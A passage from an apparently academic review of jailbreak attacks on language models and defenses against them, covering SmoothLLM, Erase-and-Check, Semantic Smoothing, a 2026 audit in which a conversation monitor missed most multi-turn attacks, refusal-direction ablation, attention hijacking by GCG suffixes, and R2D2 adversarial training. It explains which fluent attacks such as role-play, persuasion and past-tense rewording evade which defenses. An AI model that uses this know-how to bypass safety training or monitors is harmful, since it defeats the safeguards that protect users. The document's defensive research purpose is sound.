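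A role-play scenario placed before an intact request is an intermediate case. Another mode of Erase-and-Check deletes each continuous block of up to $d$ tokens in turn, from any position, which would eventually remove the scenario. For a 300-token scenario and a 20-token request, the filter would have to check about 50,000 versions, and each check adds a chance of a false alarm. When they deleted tokens only from the end, the filters let through at least 97% of harmless prompts, but those prompts averaged about 15 tokens, and real requests are often much longer.

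### Semantic Smoothing

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, keep the vote but rewrite the prompt instead of changing random characters. A language model rewrites each of ten copies in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing or reformatting. A small trained network chooses rewrites to suit the prompt. The method has no formal guarantee.

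Rewriting removes much of a typical gibberish suffix, since even a spell-checker changes most of it. It is less effective against a persuasive prompt because a faithful paraphrase preserves the prompt's meaning, including its reasons or fiction. An unfaithful rewrite might drop the fiction, but it would also drop details that harmless users care about. In one example, a PAIR prompt set a story in a world where crime is legal. Correcting the spelling left the prompt almost unchanged. A summary dropped the lawless world but kept the fictional character and the instruction to open the reply agreeably. The trained network chose summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and spelling and tense changes more often for harmless prompts.

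Unexpectedly, paraphrasing often turned a GCG suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request to answer humorously or in the form of a software test. Ji and colleagues sorted 100 of these paraphrases by hand and found familiar tactics, including role-play and unusual output formats, in 83. When people saw an answer and two candidate paraphrases, they picked the matching one 74% of the time, against 50% by guessing, which suggests that the paraphrasing model wasn't simply inventing sensible readings for nonsense. Some suffixes therefore seem to carry meaning for the target model, as fluent attacks do.

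### Results on PAIR and AutoDAN

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against both GCG and PAIR, using ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed in each copy. The table gives attack success rates and includes a perplexity filter for comparison. It omits Llama 2, on which neither attack had a success rate above 4% even without a defense.

| Target | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, perplexity filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM |
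|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success by 97% or more wherever GCG succeeded often enough to measure a reduction. It reduced PAIR's success by 43% on Vicuna, 84% on GPT-3.5 and 50% on GPT-4. The paper's main text reports a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5, but these figures imply about sixfold. The GPT-3.5 result deserves little weight because the perplexity filter did almost as well there. As with the earlier perplexity results, many of those prompts probably failed on resubmission for reasons unrelated to the defense. PAIR succeeded about 42% less often with SmoothLLM than with the filter on both Vicuna and GPT-4, and 20% less often on GPT-3.5.

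So some protection carries over to PAIR, although the character changes may not be the only cause. The vote alone would stop many of the prompts that first worked by luck. For example, a prompt that works 40% of the time would succeed on a majority of ten unaltered copies only 17% of the time.

Ji and colleagues compared several defenses on 50 harmful requests. In one test, they reused prompts made for the undefended model. In the other, they ran the attack against the defended model, so it could adapt to the defense. The table shows their results for Vicuna, along with the share of detailed instructions that the model still followed correctly.

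| Defense | GCG, reused | PAIR, reused | AutoDAN, reused | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM (scattered replacements) | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |
| Paraphrasing only, with vote | 12% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 40.7% |
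| Summarizing only, with vote | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Semantic Smoothing, trained choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

The adaptive columns are more informative because the reused prompts had all worked on undefended Vicuna, so any that failed by chance count in the defense's favor. On Llama 2, PAIR's undefended success was 86% in the first test and 16% in the second, which shows how different the two sets of prompts were. In the adaptive test on Vicuna, Semantic Smoothing still cut PAIR's success by 55% and AutoDAN's by 53%, with little loss of usefulness. Its network had been trained on GCG and PAIR prompts but not on AutoDAN's. Paraphrasing alone cut PAIR's success by only 16%, as expected of a rewrite that keeps the meaning.

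Erase-and-Check did well against PAIR even though its guarantee doesn't apply to rewritten requests. In this test, the target model itself acted as the safety filter, checking 20 shortened versions of each prompt and blocking the prompt if it flagged any of them. Checking so many versions also made it more likely to block harmless prompts, and the share of instructions followed fell by half.

### The August 2026 audit

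These experiments used models from 2023 and fluent prompts that an attacking program had written or refined. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit from August 2026, tested newer models on 100 fluent jailbreaks collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and research datasets. The tactics were mostly role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and rephrased requests. The audit ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled the answers, and three people checked a subset.

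The audit covered six defenses and produced 13,800 records. Five of the defenses were SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check, Semantic Smoothing, a perplexity filter, and Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies of the prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote. The audit tested the sixth, a conversation monitor, separately on attacks spread over four turns. Pratap and colleagues stated each defense's assumption and predicted, before looking at the data, what would happen if fluent prompts violated it. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that $\alpha$ would approach zero and that the vote would reproduce the undefended model's behavior. The table gives success rates in percent.

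| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter | Multi-turn, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 75.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 | 59.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
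| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 | 42.10 |

No defense lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 points, and SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing raised it. With Erase-and-Check, the rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (50% was 198 tokens on average). This would be expected if the attack doesn't depend on a block of text at the end of the prompt. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved the rate on Granite but raised it on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues explain that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing 30%, so filling the gaps tends to rebuild the attack.

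The largest increase was on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that random characters leave the scenario intact while disturbing the wording the model had learned to refuse. The vote also favors prompts that work more than half the time, but that alone could raise a 24% rate to about 30% at most.

DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it in 75.7% of conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks, or 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Those conversations seem to have been attack attempts too, so some of the 523 alarms may have been correct. The audit gives no success rate for the same conversations without the monitor, so these results don't show how much the monitor affected the success rate.

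### Noise and missing comparisons

Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defense, so adding one could only leave their attack success rate at zero or appear to raise it. Any evidence of protection has to come from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite, against which a combined 80 of 200 attacks succeeded without a defense.

Two of the defenses also help gauge the noise in these results. As designed, a perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so neither can make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Yet Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% in the perplexity column, and DeepSeek-r1's rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check. These increases must come from differences between runs or from the way the audit implemented the defenses. Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% in the perplexity column, although the perplexity score never triggered the filter. A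 separate rule based on token ratios caught 803 of the 3,000 records and may account for part of that fall, but it can't explain the increases.

Changes of 5 to 13 points can therefore appear even when the mechanism being tested does nothing, so the 14-point rise on Phi-4 is much less striking. Its p-value is about 0.03, uncorrected for the 30 model-defense comparisons, and one or two results at that level can occur by chance. The evidence that the defenses help is no stronger. On Phi-4 and Granite combined, Erase-and-Check reduced successful attacks from 80 to 63, but the perplexity column shows the same reduction.

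Some of the Erase-and-Check records are also hard to interpret. In 283 of them, every shortened version counted as unsafe, which should have blocked the prompt, but 91 of these were successful jailbreaks. The audit included no optimized suffixes, so it doesn't confirm that its versions of the defenses would have stopped GCG, and it can't by itself measure how much of that protection carries over to fluent attacks. Its configuration for Semantic Smoothing lists seven rewrites but no trained method for choosing among them. In Ji and colleagues' adaptive test on Vicuna, choosing rewrites at random lowered PAIR's success rate only from 76% to 58%, while the trained method lowered it to 34%.

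The attacks in the audit were not adaptive, which should have made them easier to defend against. An attacker who knew about SmoothLLM could keep only the prompts that still work after random typing errors. The lack of protection is therefore more credible than the claim that some defenses do harm. On Phi-4 and Granite, 87 of 200 attacks succeeded under SmoothLLM, and the data show no sign of a reduction close to the 97% or more that it achieved against GCG.

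The partial success against PAIR may still be real. Some of PAIR's prompts probably come close to failing, so a little noise or a vote is enough to stop them. The prompts in the audit averaged about 400 tokens and came from public collections, where people tend to share what works reliably. If that explains the difference, altering the prompt stops only the less reliable fluent attacks.

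## What the two kinds of attack do inside a model

Filters and prompt alterations work on the text of a prompt, and a gibberish suffix looks little like a persuasive paragraph. The two attacks may have more similar effects inside the model, because both must get it to answer a request it would normally refuse. If they do this through the same internal process, a defense that protects that process could stop both. Researchers need a model's weights to study this, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, most of them small.

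### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to properties of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the mean activations:

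$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ denotes the activations at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. The positions $i$ cover the *chat-template tokens* after the instruction, which are the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's answer. Each layer and position gives one candidate vector, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. The *refusal direction* $\hat{r}$ is this vector scaled to length 1.

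To remove the direction from a set of activations $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

Thirteen chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they produced harmful answers when the direction was removed at every layer and token position. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The prompts stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behavior.

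But a single direction doesn't account for all refusals. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from the weights, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of 159 requests, about as many as under GCG. But three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of requests with their standard safety instructions, and to 61% to 80% without them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

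### Evidence for a shared process

Arditi and colleagues also examined one optimized suffix on Qwen 1.8B. Adding it to 128 harmful instructions reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length had little effect.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, extended the comparison to fluent attacks. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks to 400 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Successful prompts from all four attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction, much more than chance would explain. To test whether this shift caused the jailbreaks, they ran the successful prompts again while holding the activity along the refusal direction at its average for the same requests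 without an attack. This effectively disabled all four attacks.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak, including GCG, role-play and demands for a particular writing style, to 352 harmful requests on four models. For each type that worked well, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, the mean difference in activations between a request with the jailbreak and the same request without it. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

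They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed 20 previously successful jailbreaks of each type. The GCG vector cut the success rate from 100% to 0% on all three models for which they computed one, even though most of the jailbreaks in this test were readable. Vectors from readable jailbreaks left an average success rate of at most 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left success rates of 57% to 71%, so noise alone stopped some attacks, but far fewer.

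These interventions are good evidence that both kinds of attack succeed by weakening refusal, but they reveal little about how a prompt weakens it. The prompt might keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or it might keep that recognition from triggering a refusal. Restoring activity along the refusal direction works in both cases, so it doesn't show which one happened. Subtracting a jailbreak vector probably works in a similar way, since each vector contains a push away from refusal and subtracting it pushes the model back.

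Suffixes also tend to work better when they push the model's activations further away from refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests they were not made for. With other factors at their average, a push one standard deviation stronger went with roughly triple the odds of success on Llama 3.2 1B and 37 times the odds on Llama 2 7B. Rewarding this push during the search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1%, so the causal evidence is much weaker than the correlation.

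Jailbreaks that work on several models provide another kind of evidence. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness of ten answers. They counted two models as similar if the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' activation spaces. Strength on one model generally predicted success on another better when the models were similar, and it was never a weak predictor for highly similar pairs. To test whether similarity helps cause transfer, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them.

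Jailbreaks therefore seem to exploit general features of how models represent text, not just accidents of one model's safety training. But the transfer of attacks between models doesn't show that a defense against one strategy carries over to others. Two similar models could share 33 separate weaknesses, one for each strategy, and a defense against one would leave the other 32.

### How suffixes take over the last tokens

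The evidence for different routes is clearest for GCG. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These eight normally took information mainly from the harmful instruction, but when the optimized suffix was attached, they took it from the suffix instead.

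Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how GCG suffixes act inside a model, using 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the chat-template tokens just before the answer, and nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. They also copied the attention outputs at those template tokens from successful attacks into failed attempts at the same request, and most of the failed attempts then succeeded. These interventions show that a GCG suffix jailbreaks the model mainly through its effect on those few template tokens.

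To measure how strongly a suffix dominates those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $y$ at the last template token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If $y_S$ is the suffix's contribution, its share is

$$D_S = \frac{\langle y_S,\, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

and the shares of all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that demands a cooperative opening. They call this *hijacking*. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer they examined most closely.

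Gibberish and fluent attacks may differ only in degree, since Ben-Tov and colleagues also found strong hijacking in handwritten jailbreaks, though less than in gibberish ones. Their comparison did not include persuasive paragraphs, which have no separate suffix to measure.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then turned the finding into a defense. They reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, each to a tenth of its size. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two points. They tested the defense only against GCG. It should be much less effective against a persuasive paragraph if, as seems likely, the paragraph spreads its influence over many tokens.

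Some suffixes also have an effect that a person could put into words. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, trained suffixes on harmless questions and answers so that the model would always answer in a certain format. On Llama 2 7B, a suffix for numbered lists produced the format on 87% of new harmless prompts. Added to 520 harmful requests, it obtained harmful answers to 68%, although its training data contained nothing harmful. A suffix for poems was just as good at producing poems but obtained no harmful answers. (On the more weakly trained Mistral 7B, both suffixes broke safety training.)

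Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's final activations for the full prompt with those for the request alone and for the suffix alone, using versions of the two suffixes made of numerical vectors instead of tokens. The activations for the full prompt correlated more strongly with those for the suffix than with those for the request when the suffix asked for a list (0.78 and 0.47), but less strongly when it asked for a poem (0.54 and 0.95). This fits the hijacking account, in which a suffix has to outweigh the request, and Ji and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing often turns GCG suffixes into readable instructions about style or format. Some suffixes may therefore be compressed and unusually forceful versions of an instruction that a fluent attack would spell out.

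### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm and comply anyway. It is hard to tell these cases apart using the refusal direction, because researchers find it by comparing harmful instructions, which models refuse, with harmless ones, which they answer. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

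More recent work tries to separate harmfulness from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes 2025 experiments in which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which would allow a prompt to activate one without the other.

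This affects how to read Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's earlier finding that successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models they tested. They measured that signal at the end of the instruction, where the refusal signal also appears. When they averaged over the whole instruction, the reduction was smaller on three of the four models. The size of the reduction also did not match an attack's success. One role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B but reduced the harmfulness signal only modestly.

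In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't alter the activations at the request's own tokens, and any sign of harm there remains intact. The suffix can only change how the model uses that information at later tokens. A role-play scenario can come before the request, so it can also change how the model processes the request itself.

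In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured how much role-play reduces refusals. They placed harmful requests, word for word, inside four role-play settings, such as a military intelligence assignment and a historical case analysis, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. Across four models, including Qwen3 14B from 2025, refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99% without role-play and fell to 10% or less with it.

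Let $r$ be the mean difference in activations between harmful requests and their harmless twins without role-play, and $\delta$ the same difference with role-play. The score $\langle\delta, r\rangle/\lVert r\rVert^2$ is near 1 if the original difference remains under role-play and near 0 if it disappears. When role-play had overturned a refusal, the score in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens before the answer. When the model still refused, the score at the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The high score at the request shows that information about harm is still present there, but the model may not use it as a judgment of harm.

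Interventions again support a causal role for the last tokens. Restoring the missing difference at the template tokens brought refusal back to 100% in some settings, although Chowdhury and colleagues used the same requests to compute the correction and to test it. They confirmed a narrower result on 258 held-out requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points when they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from a run without the scenario. But a broader correction for the scenario's effect raised refusals of the harmless twins by 34 points on Llama and 87 points on Gemma.

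GCG suffixes and role-play both seem to leave information about harm intact at the request but weaken refusal at the template tokens just before the answer. GCG suffixes weaken refusal by outweighing the request, while role-play uses a scenario and closing instructions that are more effective together than apart. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 38 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54.

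This may not hold for persuasion. The role-play settings give a professional reason for the request, much as persuasive prompts do, but they still state it plainly. A persuasive rewrite can remove the words that mark a request as harmful, so the model may not detect the harm. None of these experiments included the persuasion techniques in Zeng and colleagues' catalog.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

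The strongest evidence against a shared process comes from *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. They report 10,800 attempts on each of five models, a total that presumably includes the 300 prompts without an attack. Each probe used only the activations at the last token of the prompt.

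On attack methods seen in training, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral 8B, which had little safety training, did consistently better. The most successful method on every model was readable, so probes can fail to generalize even from one readable attack to another. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of prompts.

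The probes may instead have learned to recognize each method and whether it usually works. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Ministral, the median was 26% and the highest was over 90%. A probe that relied on these differences would have no useful information about a new method and could easily do worse than chance, even if all the methods weakened refusal in the same way. Kirch and colleagues also say that a universal feature may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

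A probe that fails to generalize can still be useful, as their own interventions show. When they used probes trained on all the methods to push activations toward refusal, the models answered an average of 5% of 100 plain harmful requests, down from 21%. Pushing the other way raised the share to 41%. These results are compatible with the jailbreak-vector experiments, because a probe has to recognize an attack from traces that can differ between methods, while an intervention only has to change the outcome.

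### What each account predicts for training

If both kinds of attack succeed by weakening a model's refusal signal, training the model to refuse even when that signal is weak should protect against both. Yu and colleagues tested this with ReFAT. During training, they repeatedly removed the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. They did not generate attack prompts for training, and they left the refusal direction in place when they tested the finished model. The table compares attack success rates against the ReFAT model with those against the original model and a model trained on the same refusals without the removal.

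| Model | GCG, original | GCG, refusals only | GCG, ReFAT | PAIR, original | PAIR, refusals only | PAIR, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |

Compared with the original models, ReFAT reduced GCG's success by 51% to 81% and PAIR's by 62% to 77%. The text-based defenses protected much less evenly against the two attacks. With ReFAT, Llama and Gemma answered almost the same share of harmless but risky-sounding requests as before, while Mistral's share fell from 92% to 88%, the same as with refusals only. However, PAIR is mostly role-play, so these results don't establish how well ReFAT would work against persuasion.

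If the routes matter more, training on one kind of attack text should carry over poorly to the other. A model trained on GCG suffixes could learn to keep its attention on the request when a block of strange tokens follows it, but that wouldn't help when the whole request is a reasonable-sounding paragraph. Training on persuasive prompts could teach a model to reject excuses, yet it could still lose track of the request when a suffix takes over the last tokens.

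Recognizing harm is distinct from refusing, so strengthening the link between the two, as *HARC* proposes, should help against any attack that leaves recognition intact. Such attacks seem to include GCG and much role-play. A model that doesn't recognize the harm in a disguised request needs examples of disguised requests.

Training may also change how refusal works inside the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, which makes removing any single one less effective. Some of the GCG suffixes that still worked after ReFAT made Llama answer in Italian or slang, which points to other routes of attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model's defenses were weaker in those cases because they had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions.

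## Training on optimized suffixes and embedding perturbations

ReFAT protected about equally against GCG and PAIR without using any attack text. A more common approach is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse those attacks. Optimized suffixes suit this purpose because a program can produce them without human writers. Small changes to a model's internal numbers take even less compute to produce. Neither kind of attack uses persuasion, so testing a model trained on either one against fluent attacks directly shows whether the protection carries over.

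### The min-max problem

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in T(x_i)}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its correct output, $\ell$ is the loss, and $T(x_i)$ is the set of changes an attacker may make to $x_i$. The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ that gives the model $f_\theta$ the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that worst-case loss. Training alternates between the two steps, so new attacks are computed against the updated weights.

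For an image classifier, $T(x)$ usually contains changes too small for a person to notice, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. An attacker of a chat model wants a particular harmful answer, so the inner step searches for the change that makes that answer most likely. The outer step then makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. (The two steps now use different losses, so this is no longer strictly a min-max problem.)

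The choice of $T(x)$ matters most for whether the defense also works against other attacks, because the model trains only on attacks from that set.

### How R2D2 works

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) was the first method to make this kind of training work on a chat model with real attack text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HarmBench*, along with a benchmark of harmful requests. Jain and colleagues had earlier tried training on a fixed set of attack prompts, with poor results, whereas R2D2 updates its attacks throughout training.

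The main obstacle was cost, since GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 test cases and improves them a little at a time. Each test case consists of an attack prompt $x_i$ and the harmful opening $t_i$ that GCG tries to obtain. Training repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the model in its current state.
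3. Compute the losses and update the model's weights.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Two of the losses concern the attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

The away loss penalizes the harmful opening. It is 2.3 when the model gives that opening a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so it has little effect once the opening is unlikely. The toward loss rewards a fixed refusal sentence. A third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. R2D2 minimizes the sum of all three.

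Training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 test-case updates would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours.

### R2D2's results

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The models compared date from 2023 or early 2024.

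Zephyr 7B is the better comparison for measuring how well R2D2's protection carries over to other attacks, because it has the same base model and similar fine-tuning but no R2D2. The table gives attack success rates on all 400 text requests in HarmBench, and these differ slightly from the figures in the paper's main text. In both Zero-Shot and Stochastic Few-Shot, a language model writes the prompts, but only Stochastic Few-Shot uses feedback from the target model.

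| Attack | Kind of prompt | Zephyr | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimized suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | Optimized suffix | 62.5% | 4.9% | 92% |
| GCG, transferred | Optimized suffix | 61.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| PEZ | Optimized suffix | 62.5% | 2.9% | 95% |
| GBDA | Optimized suffix | 62.8% | 0.2% | >99% |
| UAT | Optimized suffix | 62.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
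| AutoPrompt | Optimized suffix | 60.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| AutoDAN | Role-play around the request | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Human jailbreaks | Handwritten template | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Zero-Shot | Written by a model | 60.0% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | Written by a model | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| PAIR | Rewritten by a model | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | Rewritten by a model | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |
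| TAP, transferred | Rewritten by a model | 69.3% | 54.3% | 22% |
| PAP, top five techniques | Persuasive rewrite | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| Direct request | No attack | 65.8% | 14.2% | 78% |

R2D2 cut the success rate of every optimized-suffix attack by more than 90%, including attacks that used optimizers other than GCG. It cut the success rates of PAIR, TAP and PAP by only 9% to 26%. GCG worked far more often on Llama 2 7B Chat than on R2D2, but the fluent attacks worked less often. PAIR and TAP each succeeded on only 9.3% of requests and PAP on 2.7%.

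R2D2 also greatly reduced the success of AutoDAN and the handwritten jailbreaks, so readability alone doesn't explain the pattern. Both add readable text around a request but leave its wording unchanged. The reductions are almost the same as for plain requests, so R2D2 may simply have taught the model to refuse those requests, with or without the added text. PAIR, TAP and PAP reword the request itself. Zero-Shot is an exception if its prompts also differ much from the original requests, but they may not.

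Zephyr is an imperfect baseline because its developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers. It answered about two-thirds of the requests without any attack. Persuasion worked only half as often as asking plainly, perhaps partly because the indirect wording drew less specific answers. The 26% reduction for PAP is therefore weak evidence of how R2D2 would affect persuasion against a model that normally refuses. After R2D2 training, however, persuasion succeeded more often than plain requests (24.3% against 14.2%).

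On HarmBench's 100 contextual requests, which come with a background text, adding an optimized suffix made R2D2 much less likely to comply. R2D2 still gave harmful answers to 48% of the plain requests, but the rate fell to 21% with a GCG suffix and to zero with transferred GCG or UAT suffixes. Zephyr's rate was 86% on the plain requests and 77% to 90% with the same suffixes. R2D2 seems to have learned in part to treat gibberish as a reason to refuse, which can't help against fluent persuasion.

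Mazeika and colleagues also noticed the weaker gains against PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, and concluded that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks to give general protection. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model, but Xhonneux and colleagues later found that R2D2 refused more than half of 40 harmless commands.

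### Requests in the past tense

A fluent attack doesn't have to use persuasion or fiction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any worked.

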